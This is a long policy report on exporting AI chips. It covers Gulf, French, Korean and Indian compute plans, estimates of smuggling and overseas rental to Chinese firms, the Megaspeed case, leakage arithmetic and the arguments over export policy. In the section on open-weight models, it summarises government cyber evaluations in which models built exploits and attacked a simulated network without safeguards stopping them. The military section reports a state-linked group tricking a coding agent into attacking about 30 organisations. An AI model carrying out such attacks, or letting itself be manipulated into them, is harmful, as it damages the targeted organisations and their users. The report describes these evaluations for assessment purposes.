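The UAE is more likely to be short of skilled people than of chips. Just Security cites a workforce report which estimates that the share of AI specialists who studied in the country where they work is only about 15 per cent in the UAE, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. Foreign specialists can train a frontier model, but they can also leave, for example because of a war.

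The case for running models at scale is much stronger. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished first phase could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, though his company is selling the service. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to plan drilling, logistics and sales with OpenAI's models. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that ADNOC expects plans that once took months to take hours. ADNOC already has a 70-billion-parameter model built on more than 50 years of its own records.

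How soon the UAE can do this at scale depends on construction. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found it unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and everything beyond it existed only on paper. At the Middle East Institute memo's ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 200 megawatts would support 100,000 chips. At Just Security's ratio of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, it would support 70,000. Chavez's figure of about 100,000 chips for Stargate's first phase therefore seems to refer to the opening 200 megawatts, not the whole gigawatt. Under the previous section's assumptions, 100,000 chips could run about 1.3 million copies of a large model at once, roughly one for every nine residents.

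Evidence of bargaining power is harder to interpret. In 2025 the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for chips. In July 2026 it got far easier access to chips and, as Just Security reads the deal, made no new security commitments. But no large American tenant depended on the campus by then. Just Security mentions Emirati support in the Iran war and the Trump family's business ties to Sheikh Tahnoun, and either would explain the easier terms better than the campus does.

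### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51 per cent of Humain, and the state oil company Aramco owns the other 49 per cent, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain.

Control over scheduling varies by site, so an assessor needs to check what Humain controls at each one. At the data centres planned with Nvidia, Chavez expects Humain to own and operate everything, which would give it more freedom than any other Gulf deal he examined. In a separate project, Amazon will operate the cloud while Humain builds its models on top. At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, DataVolt will own and run the site, and the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts.

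Saudi officials describe the Nvidia sites as a national asset for training models for government, industry and universities, and Humain already offers an Arabic-language model. But its recent orders seem intended mainly for commercial customers. In October 2026 the company announced about 27,000 more chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that some 6,000 Blackwell chips will serve cloud customers from the end of 2026, and that about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips would follow from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. An unnamed American client would take 50 of the second batch's 70 megawatts, or about 15,000 chips if power is divided evenly among them. Humain would keep around 12,000 chips across the two batches for its own cloud. Those would be enough for a serious training run if the cloud's customers could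 do without them, but the plan does not reserve them for training.

Humain currently needs its tenants more than they need it. It plans to sign customers first and then borrow against their contracts (EnterpriseAM, *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW*, 2026), so a large tenant can bargain hard before the data center is built. That could change once a tenant has moved in. Humain aims to reach 3 gigawatts by 2030, and a company that had put a tenth of its computing there couldn't replace that capacity within a few months.

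On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* that up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centres and the rest to QAI, a state-owned company. An estimate of what Qatar could train for itself should start from the 100,000 chips going to QAI, while its potential hold over American firms depends mostly on the 200,000 in American-owned data centres.

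### France, South Korea and India

France has a domestic developer, Mistral, that has already trained large models. The Paris company, founded in 2023, trained its December 2025 model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 H200 chips. By our calculation, those chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed money for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 GB300 processors, which could perform about 10²⁶ operations in the same time. Mistral will own these chips, schedule work on them and train models on them, which no Gulf company has yet shown it can do at this scale. Foreign money is involved in France too, since the Abu Dhabi investor MGX is backing a Paris data centre with Mistral as its main tenant. Mistral has also agreed to develop AI with Humain, so extra compute in France may increase what Saudi Arabia can run.

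South Korea has both domestic ownership and several competing developers. In October 2025 Nvidia announced more than 260,000 chips for the government and four Korean groups, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. This is an announced figure, so it is comparable with the first column of the Gulf table. The government has also run a contest in which teams train models from scratch and lose state support if they fall behind, which gives an assessor regular evidence of what Korean developers can do. South Korea's bargaining power comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and has little to do with hosting.

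India buys computing time for its companies. The government subsidises a shared pool of tens of thousands of chips and allotted 4,096 H100s to Sarvam, a Bangalore start-up, to build a national language model. In 90 days those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Early in 2026 Sarvam released models of 30 billion and 105 billion weights, aimed largely at Indian languages. With a population of 1.4 billion, India stands to gain most from running models cheaply for many people, and a subsidised pool suits that well.

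### Whether compute has become capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, which allows a rough check on all these countries. In the May 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. A talk on a similar index, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, put the United States and China far ahead and named France and South Korea among the notable contributors behind them. Artificial Analysis, which compiles that index, tracks each country's leading models over time in *AI Trends*, so an official can update the comparison before each decision.

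The scores also show that a lack of chips can't fully explain this ranking. Epoch AI (2026) gives Grok 4, from July 2025, a score of 147 and estimates that its training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one eighty-sixth as much. These compute estimates are rough, especially for Grok 4, and exclude earlier experiments. Moonshot may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models. Even so, either the chips Mistral used for Large 3 or those India allotted to Sarvam could have completed the final training run for Kimi K2.5 in under 90 days, and G42's 35,000 processors could do it in about two days.

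This suggests judging a country by the best model it has built after a year with several thousand modern chips. If that model scores well below 148, more chips alone are unlikely to bring the country to the frontier soon, because it lacks people, methods or data, or has chosen to build something else, as India partly has. If the model scores near 148, a large shipment could matter a great deal, because the country's developers know how to use the chips.

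### The objection from open-weight models

A critic of export limits can reply that capability spreads anyway, because anyone can download open-weight models such as Kimi. A country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model can still get a slightly older one for free.

Measurements put the best open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. The gap is somewhat longer for cyber abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared release dates for models of equal skill and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of 6 to 7 months.

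These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can lower the scores and make the gap look larger than it is. A lag of between four months and a year fits all this evidence.

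In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released its weights. In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. CAISI (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

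In the other test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a job that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

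The evaluators called the results preliminary. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, and the evaluators had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users of the closed models face. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so any government with the hardware can now run the model. Later open models can do more. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that were published but not yet distributed to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

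The objection is therefore largely right about access to a single copy of a model. Refusing chips won't stop a host government from using a capable model on a modest number of targets. AISI estimates that one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How many copies, and whose next model

The number of chips a country has still determines how many copies of a model it can run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, so one copy needs most of the memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's newest Blackwell processors. A university could afford one such server, but a government that wanted the model to read every tax return, or to search all the country's software for flaws, would need thousands.

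Each attempt in AISI's test could use up to 100 million tokens. On the earlier assumptions about model size and speed, the 750 H100s at the remote-access threshold could perform about 160 such attempts a day, and 35,000 GB300s about 19,000 (arithmetic). The ratio of roughly 120 to 1 is more reliable than either number, because the calculation treats every token as newly generated, although chips process input text faster than they generate new text. Renting is not always an alternative, because the developers' own customers compete for the same hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

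Downloading a model also leaves a country dependent on whoever trains the next one. Moonshot or Alibaba can stop publishing weights, and Beijing could order them to. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to smaller states as a hedge against losing American services, but they consider that hedge more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. A country with its own large cluster and a competent developer could continue developing the last published model. Without the cluster, it could adapt that model to its language or its ministries' needs but would fall further behind each month.

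### Military, surveillance and cyber use

The Gulf governments describe their aims in civilian terms. The UAE wants to move its economy away from oil and become a world centre for AI. Saudi Arabia talks about national models for public services, industry and research. Chavez treats military use and mass surveillance as risks that an exporter should screen for. The public record doesn't document either use of the chips licensed in November 2025.

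There is documented evidence of earlier surveillance by the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In September 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that they had provided hacking services through a company in the UAE. The New York Times reported in 2019 that ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a spying tool for Emirati intelligence. The app's makers denied this, but the Associated Press found that G42 had been its only registered shareholder. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee who had passed information about users to Saudi Arabia of acting as its agent. None of these operations needed a frontier model, but they are evidence of what the two states were willing to do. The main obstacle to doing more was the number of people needed to read the material collected. Large-scale inference removes that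 obstacle, so an assessor of this risk should look at the chips that state bodies can use without a foreign operator seeing the work.

Military use is easier to document in France, where the armed forces ministry announced an agreement in January 2026 giving the military access to Mistral's models. American officials are unlikely to object, but the agreement suggests that a government with a capable domestic developer will put that developer's models to military use quickly and openly.

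The best-documented case of AI use in cyber operations dates from 2025, when a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and broke into a small number of the targets. The group used a commercial service, not exported chips, and Anthropic detected the campaign because it could monitor the use of its own model. If a government ran downloaded weights on its own chips, no supplier could monitor its use in this way.

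## Judging how much would reach China and other restricted buyers

A host state's own plans account for only part of the risk in a shipment. Smugglers may move some of the chips on to China, and Chinese companies may rent others remotely. An assessor should estimate the two separately. Smuggling leaves fewer chips in the data centre than customs officers recorded, and the exporting country can rarely recover the missing ones. Rented chips stay in place, so counting them reveals nothing, and the evidence is instead in contracts, payments and login records. Location checks can therefore expose smuggling, but limiting rental requires rules on whom a data centre may serve.

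### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Later estimates build on this study.

The researchers modelled two smuggling routes: shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and working cloud companies in third countries that buy in bulk and send part of each purchase onward. For each unknown, such as the number of companies or the size of their orders, they chose a plausible range, based mostly on press investigations. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and recorded the totals. As a separate check, they found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though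 sellers may exaggerate and CNAS calls these data patchy. The median estimate is that smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a larger estimate for a longer period, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. The figure comes from averaging two estimates. The supply-side estimate adds up the publicly alleged cases, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales the result up for undetected cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The demand-side estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by sales per dealer, which gives a median of 700,000. Averaging two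 lopsided distributions pushes the combined median up, so the supply-side figure is about as defensible as the headline one.

The supply-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A detection rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent, and there is little evidence to choose between them.

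ChinaTalk's April 2025 estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is fairly close to Epoch AI's, but the agreement adds little confidence because both estimates draw on CNAS. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. All three estimates cover only China. An assessor has much less evidence for judging a buyer with ties to Russia or Iran.

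### Prosecutions and their quantities

Prosecutors have given firmer numbers, although courts have not yet tested most of them. The table uses the quantities Epoch AI compiled in April 2026.

| Case | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro | About 80,000 | US indictment |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | Singapore fraud case |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | Singapore fraud case |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | US plea deal |
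| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | US charges |

The case against employees of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, is four times as large as the others combined. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly state that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but not how much of the rest did. They also allege that the front company could not have stored or used most of what it bought, so Epoch AI assumes that at least half the total reached China.

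The Singapore cases concern deals worth a total of $390 million. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would receive the goods. AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips* reports that the servers went to Malaysia and that Singapore's home affairs minister said the police did not know whether they had stayed there. Epoch AI counts these chips as diverted, then lowers its total to allow for allegations that may prove wrong.

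Singapore brought fraud charges because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Prosecutors elsewhere in the region may have even fewer legal options. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes a researcher who says that Indonesia has no dedicated export control law and that Thailand has not fully implemented its own. A lack of prosecutions in Indonesia or Thailand is therefore weak evidence that chips stayed there.

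The US government counts 17 defendants in six separate smuggling investigations. Such numbers don't reliably show a trend, because one large indictment can multiply the known total. The Supermicro case and the allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. Nobody has charged Megaspeed, and without it the list's total would fall to about 171,000.

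### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

None of these figures includes rented chips. ChinaTalk modeled the rented total at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. The definitions and dates differ, but rental was probably a larger channel than smuggling by November 2026. Public information about individual tenants is less complete.

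Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports Reuters' findings from 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals. One entry lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which suggests racks of 72 processors. If so, and if the entries do not overlap, Alibaba's unit arranged to use about 76,000 processors, more than twice G42's first allotment. The matching prices also suggest that the deposit covered the full cost of the hardware, so Alibaba's unit may have paid for chips that another company formally owned. The records do not identify the final users or confirm that anyone in China logged in.

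ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor, according to industry and government sources in The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. That figure probably overstates its AI work, because a source familiar with DayOne, a large data-centre company in the region, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 per cent of DayOne's bookings and used ordinary processors there.

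In a November 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

**Smaller tenants.** In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia servers there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). In November 2025 the Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell processors to a data centre in Jakarta, where INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use them for work in finance and health care. The processors were in 32 racks that cost about $100 million, or $3.1 million each, which supports reading Alibaba's "systems" as racks.

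The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Japan through a Japanese operator, so the practice extended beyond South-East Asia.

Much of this was lawful. Epoch AI describes overseas rental as generally permitted under the rules in force in April 2026, and The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* says that serving Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent from these data centres was not illegal until Washington acted in November 2026. BIS disputes part of that history, as described earlier. Existing operators have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences for their larger Chinese customers. A Chinese tenant in a 2025 contract is therefore evidence of future demand, but not necessarily of a violation.

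### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell the two channels apart. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Tom's Hardware. It is based in Singapore and rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Press reports give three very different figures for Megaspeed's purchases. In 2024 the company planned to spend about $2 billion on Nvidia products over the following year. By November 2025 it had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion (some 136,000 processors, more than half of them Blackwells), according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath Online cites from Bloomberg. The records that Reuters reviewed total $13.3 billion for 2024 and 2025, but that sum combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it doesn't measure chips received.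 The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that it includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, citing the New York Times, reports that most of the hardware came from the American arm of a Chinese company that the United States had penalised for supplying technology to China's armed forces. Epoch AI names the supplier as Aivres, which has links to the Chinese server maker Inspur.

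A BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes. American officials worried that the company might ship it elsewhere after the visit, but had no conclusive evidence, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times investigation. Nvidia later catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors across Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than the customs data showed.

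Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. The company said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but Crypto News Navigator reports that it declined to say whether the warehouses held the rest of the chips. Nvidia has an interest in finding no diversion because it sold some of the chips. Still, some of the remaining chips could plausibly be in warehouses, so Epoch AI models the number diverted as anything from zero to 50,000.

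In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, were involved in sending servers declared for Malaysia on to another country. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence of false declarations by Megaspeed's former chief executive. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning because they judged that she had played down her role in the company. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the inquiry into Megaspeed itself and six other people remains open. It also quotes the home affairs ministry's complaint that the United States had given little help in obtaining information from Supermicro.

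**The US investigation.** The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police and interviewed the chief executive. That month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. Customs data still showed another batch of Blackwells arriving late in 2025, perhaps under earlier orders or through another supplier. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. The two departments set out this timeline in a November 2026 joint statement, and The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announced no charges.

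On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. Officials will deny licence applications for these seven by default. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names the others as Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand).

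BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of diversion, according to the filing quoted in Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. That standard concerns future diversion and does not require proof that anyone has already diverted a chip. The timing also had political causes, as the treasury secretary and several senators had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for its delay.

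Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips. Malaysia's prime minister said on 13 November that there was no indication of exports from Malaysia, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* reports that the trade ministry and customs were still checking.

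Four days after the listing, Bloomberg traced Blackwell hardware to a Shanghai data-centre project linked to Megaspeed's founder. Two Chinese companies had pledged a GB300 rack and a GB200 server as security for loans, and a serial number led back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. This is good evidence that controlled chips reached China. However, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) acknowledges that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the chips, and that it remained unclear whether the United States had authorised the shipment.

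By early December 2026, public evidence indicated that Megaspeed had made large purchases and had large contracts with an Alibaba subsidiary, but nobody had publicly shown that it had sent any chips to China.

### Warning signs and the errors they cause

**Ownership.** A buyer deserves a closer look if it recently separated from a Chinese parent or if its money comes from an unclear source. The shareholder register alone may mislead. Nvidia defended Megaspeed as a company with no Chinese shareholders, but a customer that pays for all the hardware in advance can have more influence than a shareholder. But treating every founder or investor from China as a front would exclude many legitimate firms in Singapore and Malaysia. Complicated ownership is also normal in the industry, because large data centres often belong to several funds.

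If Chinese companies have reserved most of a site, the assessor should expect them to use most of the chips unless a rule prevents it. But a tenant's name doesn't reveal what it does there, as TikTok's use of ordinary processors shows. A customer list can also look harmless because the real user buys through a reseller. And a high share of Chinese tenants is weak evidence of smuggling, because a company that can already use the chips in Johor has less reason to pay a smuggler to bring them to Shanghai.

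**Orders larger than the available power** are a sign that can be checked with arithmetic. At the Middle East Institute memo's figure of 2,000 watts per chip, 20,000 GB300 processors need about 40 megawatts. If the site can supply only 10 megawatts on the delivery date, the assessor should ask where the other 15,000 processors will go. Supermicro's customer allegedly had a mismatch of this kind, because it could not use what it bought.

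Construction delays can produce the same mismatch, since an honest operator may receive its chips months before the building is ready. A large electricity contract can have the opposite effect, making a site seem able to run more chips than it can. One former project manager told The Straits Times that operators in the region may sign for far more power than they need, to lock in the price. The assessor should therefore take the power the site can actually draw and subtract what its existing chips use.

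These signs often share a cause. For example, a company with a Chinese founder is also likely to have Chinese customers, so an assessor who counts both as independent evidence will overstate the risk.

### Expected leakage from one shipment

Suppose a new, locally owned operator in Johor wants 20,000 GB300 processors. It has a building and some customers but no record. The expected number of chips in restricted hands is:

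expected leakage = N × [p × s + (1 − p × s) × r]

Here N is the number of chips, p is the chance that the buyer diverts any, s is the share it diverts in that case, and r is the share of the remaining chips that restricted companies rent.

The smuggling estimates give a rough starting point for p × s. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 per cent of the world's stock, that stock is about 22 million. Third countries hold perhaps 10 per cent of it, or 2.2 million. If smugglers obtained all their chips from sales nominally bound for third countries, those sales totalled about 2.86 million and smugglers took about 23 per cent of them. Using Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the share is 12 to 42 per cent. This average covers both Microsoft's data centres and shell companies with no data centre, so it is a poor guide to any one buyer. The middle case below uses a lower figure, 8 per cent, because this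 buyer has somewhere to put the chips.

The other values are also judgements, with some support from known cases. Megaspeed's unexplained gap was 37 per cent of its imports, close to the 40 per cent used for s in the middle case. In the low case, restricted companies rent only the 200 processors that fall within the 12 million TPP threshold, or 1 per cent. In the high case, their share is 80 per cent, somewhat below the estimate for ByteDance in Johor.

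| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the buyer diverts chips (p) | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Share diverted if it does (s) | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of the rest rented to restricted companies (r) | 1% | 25% | 80% |
| Expected chips diverted | 100 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Expected chips rented | 200 | 4,600 | 9,600 |
| Expected total | 300 | 6,200 | 17,600 |
| Share of the shipment | 1.5% | 31% | 88% |

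The total depends most on the rented share, r. With the other values at their middle settings, moving r from 1 to 80 per cent changes the total from about 1,800 chips to about 16,300. Across the full range of p, the total varies only between about 5,100 and 8,000, and across the range of s, between about 5,750 and 7,400. For a buyer like this one, an assessor should put the most effort into finding out who the customers will be and whether anyone can enforce a limit on them.

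That order reverses if enforcement works. With r at 1 per cent, the total ranges from about 360 chips for a buyer who is almost certainly honest to about 4,200 for one who is as likely as not to divert. But if the November 2026 rule closes off rental, some rental customers may turn to smugglers, so an assessor who lowers r should consider raising p. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling in 2025 to tighter controls, which made smuggled chips more valuable.

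An expected value can also mislead about a single decision. In the middle case, the average of 1,600 missing chips comes from an 80 per cent chance that none disappear and a 20 per cent chance that 8,000 do. A government may care much more about the second outcome than the average suggests.

How long each kind of leakage lasts also matters. If a diverted chip works for five years, the 1,600 chips in the middle case provide 8,000 chip-years of computing. The 4,600 rented chips provide that much in about 21 months. If an authority discovers the rental and stops it within a year, the rental therefore provides fewer chip-years than the diversion. However, the authority cannot recover a model that the tenant has already trained and downloaded. In 90 days, at the 40 per cent utilisation used before, the 4,600 rented chips could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the estimate for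 training GPT-4 and six times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

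## Deciding whether to approve an export

Two officials can agree on what models a shipment's chips could train, what the host country would gain and how much would leak, and still disagree about whether to approve it. They may differ on what the United States gains by selling or what happens if it refuses. Serious people in Washington defend wide, narrow and conditional exports, and receiving countries have their own complaint. Much of the dispute depends on facts an assessor can check, such as how many AI chips China can sell abroad.

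### The case for wide export

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes selling American chips, models, software and standards as one package to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warns that countries that can't get the package will turn to America's rivals. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, the administration defended its Gulf deals in the same way, claiming that China would sell chips to the Middle East if the United States did not. Soliman (2025) argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have already shown a preference for American technology and could run AI services for much of Asia and Africa. He expects China to fill the gap quickly if Washington turns them away.

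This argument can hold even if Chinese chips are worse today. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. A data centre that later switches to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has to rebuild its applications, move its data and retrain its staff, so the first company to supply a country has an advantage over later sellers. According to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*, officials aligned with the administration want to act before Huawei wins long-term customers, because those customers could lead to much larger exports later.

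Supporters also hope to attract Gulf money. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that well-executed deals could tie the Gulf states to American technology and direct their capital towards American AI. Chip sales alone don't guarantee either result. Yaphe, in *Building an AI Alliance in the Middle East*, points out that the sales have earned technology companies solid profits without producing an alliance that shares American systems and standards.

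### The case for narrow export

Defenders of narrow exports argue first that chips are scarce. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), then fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that American companies can't get enough computing power at home, so the chips are worth more than the Gulf seems to be offering for them. They expect AI to reshape military and economic competition, and they don't want its infrastructure in states whose interests only partly match those of the United States. They fear that the United States, after decades of trying to escape its dependence on Middle Eastern oil, would come to depend on Middle Eastern data centres.

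Some defenders would share the chips among allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Anthropic supported the AI Diffusion Rule and has called for keeping chips in democratic countries. It also has a commercial interest in that policy, because it is a developer that competes for the same chips.

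Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare chips to uranium, which supports treating compute as a strategic asset. But their main proposal is that governments should know where every high-end chip is, and an exporter can in principle track a chip in Riyadh as well as one in Texas. Their argument therefore supports selling with conditions at least as much as refusing to sell.

### The case for conditional export

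In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe terms on which a sale would be worthwhile, beginning with its size. They consider tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk, partly because customers can already rent that much compute remotely. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres. More than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world.

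The licences of November 2025 met this standard because each covered about 88,000 H100-equivalents. The 100,000 chips a year once planned for G42 would not have met it. If they were all GB300s, G42 would have had 200,000 of them after two years, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The benchmarks apply until mid-2027, and an assessor should raise them as the largest clusters grow.

The authors want the buyer to cut its financial and ownership ties to China and Russia, remove their technology, and get American permission before moving chips. They also want regular reports on where the chips are and how the buyer protects them. They would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models on the chips but let them keep using ordinary cloud services, because the United States benefits if Chinese companies depend on foreign clouds. They warn officials not to accept investment pledges in return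 for approval, since the headline totals often include projects already under way.

The administration's policy now differs by country. It has given the UAE wide access, but its November 2026 rule is closer to conditional export. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will review licences case by case for data centres with large restricted customers. Morrison Foerster says that in Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS added by name, buyers headquartered in the United States need no licence if the exporter reports the sale.

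### The recipients' case against tiers

Barath Harithas made the case for the receiving countries in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies would have had unrestricted access, while a middle tier that included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE would have faced caps. Each middle-tier country could have imported about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with further allowances for approved companies. Harithas calculated that the cap would cover only about 13,000 GB300s, because each newer chip uses more of the TPP allowance.

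Defenders of the caps replied that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. Harithas thought that governments would resent being forbidden to compete, even if they could accept that they would probably lose. He expected middle-tier countries to seek promotion to the top tier first. If that failed, several might cooperate on what he called a "Third Way", a set of less advanced chips and open-weight models good enough for most industrial uses. The United States would then gradually lose influence, even if no country switched to Huawei.

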